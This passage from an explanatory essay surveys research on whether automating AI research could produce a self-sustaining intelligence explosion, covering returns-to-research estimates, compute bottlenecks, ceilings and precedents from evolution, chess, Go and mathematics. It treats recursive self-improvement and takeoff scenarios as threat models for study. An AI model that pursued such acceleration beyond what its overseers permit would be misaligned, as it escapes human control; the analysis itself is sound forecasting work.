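Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links and ask how strong each one is. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort. Economists express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its total strength, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

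To quantify this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assume, roughly, that doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, which puts *r* at 1. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, since 4.5 such increases would nearly double it.

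Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold labour uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

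Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger. This is consistent with METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a large speed-up as long as people and chips keep being added from outside.

The calculation is rough. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research. Both points make the true number lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which each new model probably helped more than the last, so the most recent point may have been worth considerably more. And if *r* were about 1.8 instead of the assumed 1, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The estimate is better evidence about the recent past than about automated research,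 where gains in capability could increase research effort much more because no human has to do the remaining work.

The same models show how acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes a thousand times more efficient, the other still needs as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They consider spurts likely because AI is better at improving things it can check with little effort, such as the speed of code, than at finding new designs for models.

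Acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help AI research, and those might improve quickly while AI improves much more slowly at most other work. The economy would then show little sign of the acceleration, as the fast view predicts. But the acceleration alone would not take AI past the human level in all areas, which is part of what takeoff means. For the fast view to be right, narrow progress must spill over into other work late and suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which a system built to do well on research benchmarks discovers a method that lets AI learn new tasks from very little data.

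Two of the economists write in a research note for METR that they do not find the evidence for any of the obstacles overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Chips and the wider economy

All the calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed or let it grow at a rate that AI does not affect. Even steady growth of this kind makes a large difference, because the AI workforce grows with both the chips and the software, and the two increases compound. If *r* is 0.7 and the number of chips doubles every year, software progress under fully automated research settles into a doubling about every five months instead of slowing down.

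*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, including software and computer hardware. Technological feedback means that progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Economic feedback means that AI raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns.

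Gains in one part of the economy can drive growth in another, so software research need not have an *r* above 1 by itself. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through chips and investment add another 0.4, the total is 1.1.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their account for general readers, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% automation if AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, including the production of final goods. Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate of output. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much less than returns elsewhere. In one simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors leads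 to infinite output within six years.

The low thresholds rest on the Cobb–Douglas form, which assumes that abundant AI labour on some tasks can make up for scarce human labour on others. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have argued that the tasks left to people would instead reduce the value of each additional AI worker, and the extra growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but in their model explosive growth can still happen, provided AI takes over new tasks fast enough to overcome them. The result then depends on how fast the share of tasks AI can do rises, rather than on that share today, and the 13% figure does not measure that speed.

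An economy might also pass the threshold long before anyone could tell. If the loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold requires, output can take many decades to diverge. An economy at 14% automation would look almost the same for years as one at 12%, although in the model only the first has passed the threshold.

The dispute about takeoff depends partly on which loop drives the explosion. A loop through software alone can run inside one company's data centres with little outward sign, while a loop through chips needs factories, power stations and customers, which take time to build or find. If takeoff depends on the wider loops, AI has to transform much of the economy along the way, as Christiano expects. The six-year simulation fits the gradual view better than the fast one, even though it ends in infinity. Evidence for explosive growth in general is therefore weak evidence for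 the fast view, which requires the software loop to drive the explosion alone or nearly alone.

### Ceilings

The simplest model assumes that software can become more efficient without limit, which no real program can do. Researchers who use these equations expect them to stop fitting at some point but disagree about where. Some parts of the software already have little room to improve. For example, if a piece of code uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed.

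*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists ceilings on an intelligence explosion, at very different heights. Physics sets the highest ones. The lower ones are the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do on those chips, and the limits of the available training data. Supporters of the fast view usually have the highest ceilings in mind, which leave room for AI far beyond any human. The lower ones give more support to the gradual view, since an explosion that exhausts today's methods might stop at a modest level until new hardware or data becomes available.

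Efficiency is also different from intelligence. A model of S describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers, and Ord suggests calling the result a labour explosion. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could choose to make their successors smarter as well as cheaper. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency would bring superhuman ability at everything. Current training methods work best where a computer can check the answer, so AI might do poorly at tasks whose results are hard to judge.

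### The time each loop takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a company must finish an experiment or a training run before it can use the result. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the "generation time". It ranges from seconds for changes to the program that surrounds a model, to months for training a new model, to decades for a new way of making chips.

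If this delay sets a minimum time for each generation, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can never reach infinity at a particular date, however large the gains per generation. In the example with *r* at 1.4, the seventh doubling takes 2.3 months. If each generation took three months, software would by then have to more than double within a single generation to follow the smooth curve.

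Ord expects the generation time to fall as AI takes over from people and then to reach a floor. If each generation improves capability by the same percentage, progress would accelerate during the changeover, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. This gives the gradual view some support, because the acceleration stops when there are no more human delays to remove, but it does not imply a slow takeoff. A company that doubled capability every month would improve it about 4,000-fold in a year without any further acceleration. The fast view requires only a few very productive generations, not infinite growth.

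Adding more researchers may not shorten the loop much either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over. The standard equation lacks this limit, so it allows progress at any speed given enough researchers.

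Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work together. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. With this ceiling, an *r* above 1 in the historical data is necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient.

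AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks the change from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump. He also notes that the limit on numbers does not prevent individual AI systems from becoming better researchers. His argument mainly weakens forecasts that depend on millions of copies rather than on better research taste.

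### If r changes along the way

The examples keep *r* constant for years, through improvements far larger than any data covers. But *r* could fall when AI researchers have used up the easy ideas, or when they generate more ideas than the available chips can test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how readily labour can replace computing power in research. This may also change as AI labour becomes abundant. Whitfill has described one possible result, an explosion that runs for a while and then fizzles.

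Suppose *r* is 1.4 for the first five doublings and then drops to 0.7. Software is 32 times as efficient after 37 months. The sixth doubling takes a little under four months, and each one after that takes 23% longer than the last, but doublings six through ten still take only about two and a half years in total. Software is then about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. Whether that is enough to reach AI far beyond the human level depends on how much capability each doubling adds, which the growth equation does not specify.

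The parameter could also rise. A model that treats all researchers as equally able leaves out improvements in research taste. Yudkowsky emphasizes AI that improves the intelligence doing the research, in effect claiming that *r*, measured while human brains stayed the same, is too low for automated research. Christiano would reply that AI with improving taste already takes part in research before full automation, so some of the rise should show up in the data beforehand.

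## Estimates drawn from past research

In the growth models, the outcome depends heavily on the returns parameter *r* and the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily research labour and computing power for experiments can replace each other. Economists estimate both from past research, nearly all of it done by people.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This method needs only two averages, but it can give a very inaccurate estimate when growth is uneven.

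Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared simple division of growth rates with a more careful method on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep unusually good records. They measured output by the fall in the computing power Stockfish needs to play at a given strength, and input by the number of tests developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an *r* of 2.4. Fitting the full growth equation to about 255 measurements gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If 0.83 is right, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and Stockfish's progress should eventually slow.

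Other fields have much less data. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for software progress, a doubling of efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They combined it with counts of researchers and deliberately vague starting assumptions about the parameters.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
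| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above the threshold of 1. Epoch AI, the research group where all three worked when they wrote the paper, published a summary titled *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It gives more weight to chess because the chess data are best, and concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is possible but that the evidence for one is not strong.

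Outside software, the estimates differ even more. Erdil and colleagues estimate about 0.25 for productivity in the whole US economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 7 for computer chips, which may be too high because they include gains that came from manufacturing experience and larger factories rather than research.

Forethought, a research organisation, gives most weight to computer vision among these fields because it uses the same basic methods as today's leading AI. It raises the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and by about as much again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives an *r* of roughly 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing quickly during past software progress. These adjustments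 are judgements, and are larger than the gap between the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 and the threshold of 1. Forethought puts the chance of self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, provided people do not prevent it.

### Problems with the data

For every field in the table except chess, Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, so the result depends on whom they count. In a young field, the group working on the best systems often grows much faster than the wider field because it starts with very few people. If the number of researchers who matter grew twice as fast as the number counted, the simple method would give an *r* twice as high as it should be.

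Sometimes there is no sensible way to count the research behind an improvement. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated returns to research in many industries and wanted to include the falling price of artificial light. They gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not work out whose research to count.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since progress in a field may attract more researchers. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. In the US productivity data, they could not rule out that the measured research input had no effect.

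In the simplest model, the feedback loop depends on how efficiently a company can run copies of its AI, but the output figures measure other things. The computer-vision figure covers the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure covers the number of examples a model needs. Forethought points out that training and running efficiency have improved together in at least one case. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled every 16 months, and the efficiency of running them doubled every 15.

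To calculate *r* for the companies that build the most advanced AI, outsiders have to guess how fast both software efficiency and research effort are growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives an *r* of 1. But the estimates of software progress they collect go up to tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1 with the same growth in research effort. Another study in their survey finds that efficiency in the main phase of training grows 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which would make *r* about 0.8.

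Research effort is about to become harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues have no figures for what companies spend on this kind of AI labour. They also do not expect the simple method to work if AI starts to speed up its own development, since growth would no longer be steady.

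### How much of the progress came from chips?

Even with perfect totals, economists would need to know how much of the progress came from researchers and how much from computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses rough growth rates for a leading AI company, with software efficiency tripling every year, computing power growing about 3.7-fold and labour about 2.3-fold.

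If labour is counted as the only research input, *r* is about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. Total research input then grows about 3.2-fold a year, and *r* is just below 1. If research is fully automated while chips are held fixed, only labour, with its one-third weight, can keep growing, so the strength of the feedback loop falls to about 0.3. The same history therefore supports either self-sustaining acceleration or acceleration that soon dies out.

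*I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* has the same problem with different figures. It estimates that software efficiency has grown three- to fourfold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and labour, adjusted for duplicated effort, grew 1.6-fold. If labour was responsible for all of the gains, *r* is between 2.3 and 3. If hardware was responsible, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Because both inputs grew together for years, the trend alone cannot show which one mattered more.

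### The elasticity of substitution

Ho and Whitfill's weights of one-third and two-thirds stay the same however much labour a company has. In practice, a company with millions of AI researchers might find that it needs chips far more than it used to, or that clever researchers can largely do without them. The elasticity of substitution describes this. Suppose that labour *L* and computing power *K* have equal weight and both start at 1. The standard formula is

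research output = (½ × Lᵖ + ½ × Kᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, with p = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity.

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, and output is the square root of *L* × *K*. When it is below 1, economists call the two inputs complements, because a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

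The table shows what happens to research output when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 9.1% more output | 9.5% more | 9.8% more |
| 2 times as much | 1.33 times the output | 1.41 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

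A company that hired 20% more researchers could tell these cases apart only by measuring its research output to within a fraction of a percentage point, which nobody can do. A thousand times as much labour, which AI could supply, would double output in one case and multiply it by 266 in another. Evidence from small changes to today's mix of labour and chips therefore cannot settle the dispute.

Computing power at AI companies has also grown faster than staff, so their history is mostly evidence of what happens when chips become abundant. Automated research would shift the balance the other way by making labour abundant.

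An elasticity below 1 limits how much extra labour can raise output, but the limit may be high. Extra labour can at most double output if the elasticity is 0.5, but can raise it up to 32-fold if the elasticity is 0.83. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post by Davidson, gives a similar figure of about 30 for an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. At 30 times the present pace, a year's worth of software progress would take 12 days. The pace would fall as ideas got harder to find, but a lot of progress could happen first. The fast view is compatible with a moderate shortage of chips, though an elasticity close to zero would seriously undermine it.

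### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what companies buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio. Under the standard assumption that companies minimize costs, the elasticity is the percentage increase in computing power per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power.

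Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and 11 of them are from DeepMind. Many of the figures involve guesswork:

- Staff numbers come from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages come partly from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.
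- The price of computing power is the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using.
- Research computing power is the roughest figure. A news report put OpenAI's spending on it in 2024 at one-third of what the company spent on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

They analysed the data in two ways. In the raw-compute version, research needs labour and computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace chips. In the frontier-experiment version, research needs labour and experiments nearly as large as the training runs of the leading models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

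The results differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing power becomes half as expensive but a leading model needs eight times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. In the raw-compute version, they were switching to an input that had become cheaper, so it must be a good replacement for labour. In the frontier-experiment version, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

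Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Analysis | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but one estimate of the elasticity, 0.89, falls below the important threshold of 1, making labour and computing power complements even in the raw-compute version. The practical difference could still be modest at first. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output about 16-fold, compared with 32-fold at an elasticity of 1.

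Neither version is clearly right. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were what mattered. The frontier-experiment version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu set research computing power at one-third of training computing power everywhere, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio shifted over time.

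The ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing power went into final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but they are very far apart. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Do large experiments limit progress?

The frontier-experiment version matches a common objection to the fast view, which is that some ideas improve small models but not large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at full scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. If so, a company with a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a few large experiments would still have to wait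 for the results of those experiments.

Past growth in computing power may also have made research easier, because each increase in scale let researchers look for ideas that nobody had been able to try before. This benefit would end if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought accepts that, without new scales to explore, returns could diminish faster than they have so far.

One reply is that the mix of labour and computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. In a comment under his post, Davidson found this convincing enough to favour an elasticity above about 0.83 for raw computing power. He thought the argument was weaker if research depends on near-frontier experiments.

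Another of Forethought's replies is that AI researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, but forecasting how a known design will perform is probably easier than working out which new design will do best at scale. Smaller experiments also would not remove the limit unless AI kept getting better at extrapolating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousand times smaller can run a thousand times as many useful ones, but that number still stops growing if the company's supply of chips does.

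Abundant labour could also make each experiment more valuable. AI researchers could check every design for bugs, choose the most promising ideas and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear. The possible gain depends on how much experimental effort companies waste now. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, perfect selection from the same ideas would make research at most 20 times as productive. A larger gain would require better ideas, which the formula leaves out.

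The most important reply may be that more efficient code also allows more experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of the same ability, all on the same chips. In Ho and Whitfill's example, this would raise the strength of the feedback loop from 0.3 back to just under 1. But it works only while experiments on models of that ability remain useful. If the company uses the gains to train more capable models and has to experiment on those, each large experiment needs as many chips as before.

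Companies could test these arguments directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI supplying the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. Doubling labour may be too small a change to distinguish high from low elasticities, since in the worked example it raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Giving some teams ten times as much AI labour would make the difference much clearer, because output would not quite double at an elasticity of 0.5 but would more than quadruple at an elasticity of 2.

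## Cases of passing the human level

The returns parameter and the elasticity of substitution help show whether the feedback loop sustains itself. Proponents of the fast and gradual views also disagree about how capability changes once it passes the human range, and there are a few precedents for this. Human intelligence arose quickly by evolutionary standards, and machines have overtaken the best humans at chess, at Go and, more recently, on some problems in mathematics.

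### The argument from human evolution

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only humans have built power stations and spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes from this that intelligence did not get harder to improve on the way to the human level, and that a modest change in a brain can produce a very large change in power.

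Yudkowsky bases his claim about difficulty on fossils. If returns had diminished strongly, each improvement should have taken much longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Size cannot fully explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.

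The growth in brain size still suggests that extra brain tissue became more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better algorithms had left little to gain from further thinking, natural selection would have favoured smaller brains that did the same work with less energy.

Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in the human line, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but uses population genetics to limit how large this effect could be. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. A 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and needs about 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years.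 Yudkowsky argues that if improvements to the brain had brought such small benefits, there would have been little evolution. The limit is loose because many mutations can spread at the same time.

Yudkowsky adds that there is no known reason for the difficulty of improving intelligence to rise sharply just above the human level. Steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains, so a mind that used each gain to speed up the next should accelerate. This assumes that engineers get returns at least as good as evolution did. Yudkowsky thinks they do because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Human engineers can nevertheless meet diminishing returns, as they did with the chess program Stockfish, for which *r* is estimated at about 0.8.

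Yudkowsky and Christiano argued most over the claim about a large change in power. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no dramatic result, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. He also tries converting the timescale. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and 1.4% of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it is, because nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

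### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or for building up knowledge over generations, so it could miss easy gains that AI companies would find early. Alexander compared evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions.

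Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select early humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build reactors. Since relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, there must be designs in which a small addition brings competence in many fields at once. But Christiano's point was about how long it would take developers to find such designs.

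In *continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims that must both be true for the reply to hold. Ngo gives a 50% chance that animals could easily have evolved much better cultural skills if selection had favoured them, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. If the two claims are independent, the reply has a 15% chance of being right. He still moved only slightly towards the fast view, because he was not confident that these were the right questions.

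One of Ngo's reasons for doubt is that culture may become useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain is about twenty people. A small improvement in learning therefore doubles how long knowledge lasts, even in a species under steady selection for culture. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still rise smoothly. Another commenter thought Ngo was wrong to ask how clever AI developers are, because even developers as short-sighted as evolution would make continuous progress in usefulness if they selected for it.

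Culture is another possible explanation for humanity's rapid rise. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls that Hanson regarded the human leap as a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, so they may already have received much of that gain. Pope also argues, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that humanity's rapid rise is not evidence that AI will rise suddenly.

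Human evolution is a single case that both sides can explain. It is good evidence that small changes can bring very large gains, but poor evidence about whether companies searching for such gains would find them only late.

### Chess

Elo ratings put human and machine chess players on a common scale, based on their results against rated opponents. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%, with a draw counting as half a win. Beginners start at around 800, an average club player has about 1,500, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, reached in 2014.

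AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the first complete chess program, from 1957, a rating of about 800, though the evidence for that figure is weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, passing Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated human at 2,851. Chess programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one short match does not show which player was stronger overall.

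The ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, with no noticeable change when they passed the human champion. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) traces them from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to 3,200 in 2011 and finds the trend strikingly linear. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) calculates an average gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019.

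Chess programs improved steadily, but over roughly two decades the change was large for anyone playing against them. In 1996 the best program for an ordinary computer had a rating of about 2,340, which implies a score of 5% against Kasparov, who was rated 2,851. By 2017 the best program would have scored about 95% against Carlsen at his peak.

Above the human level, progress continued but probably slowed. On the rating list that AI Impacts used, the top chess program gained about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and 40 a year from 2006 to 2023. Nearly half of the later gain came in 2008, when the testers also moved to a faster computer. Stockfish's developers report much faster progress, about 80 points a year from 2016 to 2021. They compared new versions with an old version of the same program, which may exaggerate the gain against other opponents. Stockfish 18 later added up to 46 points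 over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added up to 44 more. None of these figures suggests that progress keeps accelerating.

The ratings of chess programs rose steadily because computing power grew exponentially. A program looks ahead through possible moves, and each further move multiplies the number of positions. With ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six turns means a million. Thompson and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 points. Since the computing power these programs used grew by 38% a year, this relationship accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

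Hardware accounts for only part of the improvement in computer chess. Programs also improved year by year, so a correlation between computing power and chess ratings cannot separate the two effects. According to figures Yudkowsky collected, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while doing a fifth as many operations per second. A more direct test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30% to 50% of a recent decade's gains to computing power and the rest to better programs.

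Chess supports Christiano's expectation that capability passes the human level without a jump. But the steady improvement of chess programs depended on inputs that came from outside the programs and grew at a regular rate. If AI did the research, the growth of those inputs could speed up.

### Go

AI also crossed the human range slowly in Go, although the change looks much more sudden. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They overtook the best humans in 2017, at least 30 years later. The "few years" that people often mention covers only the progress from strong amateur to champion.

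Before 2015, no program could beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Then the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo.

| Version | Date | DeepMind's rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4,858 | Beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 |
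| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo gained about 2,040 Elo points in two years. Thompson and colleagues put the long-run average gain for Go programs at 84 points a year, so AlphaGo improved about 12 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the newer ratings depend heavily on games between DeepMind's own programs.

The top human Go player is rated around 3,800, close to AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo gained about 119 points a month up to AlphaGo Lee, 80 from Lee to AlphaGo Master, and 65 from Master to AlphaGo Zero. Progress slowed above the human level but remained far faster than the historical trend. DeepMind disbanded the team in 2017, so its series of ratings ends soon after.

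More computing power during play cannot explain the jump. A tenfold increase has typically added 246 points in Go, so a gain of 2,040 points would have required about 200 million times as much computing power. AlphaGo Master used four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee. The gains came mainly from neural networks and better ways to train them, although the training used a great deal of computing power.

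In his 2017 article, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as evidence for a fast takeoff. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, without any program improving itself. He admitted that he had not predicted this and would have lost money betting against progress that fast. A supporter of the gradual view can answer that individuals and small teams had written most earlier Go programs. DeepMind brought far more money, staff and chips to a neglected problem, and jumps should be rarer where companies already invest heavily. Companies now invest heavily in AI research, so AlphaGo is a weaker precedent than its speed of progress suggests.

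### Learning from self-play

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, starting with random moves against itself. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used these to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

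AlphaGo Zero's training by self-play was a feedback loop, and it ran very fast. After three days, the program could beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It matched AlphaGo Master after 21 days, having gained an average of more than 200 rating points a day from its random start. Over the next 19 days it gained about 330 points, or 17 a day, so its improvement continued past the human level but slowed well above it.

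DeepMind then applied the method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on AI and games, earlier chess and shogi programs relied on methods specific to each game, and the new system, AlphaZero, was the first to be both general and strong. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours of training. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million.

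The 24 hours cover only one training run, in which 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, not the years people spent inventing the method and the chips. AlphaZero's chess rating was just under 3,500, by AI Impacts' reading of DeepMind's chart. Conventional programs reached that level on the independent list a year later, in 2018. A system can therefore pass quickly through the entire human range during training and still end up close to the field's long-term trend.

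### Mathematics

Mathematics is the most recent case, and the closest to research. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That was still far below the level of a leading mathematician. In 2026 AI began to settle questions that had defeated professionals for decades:

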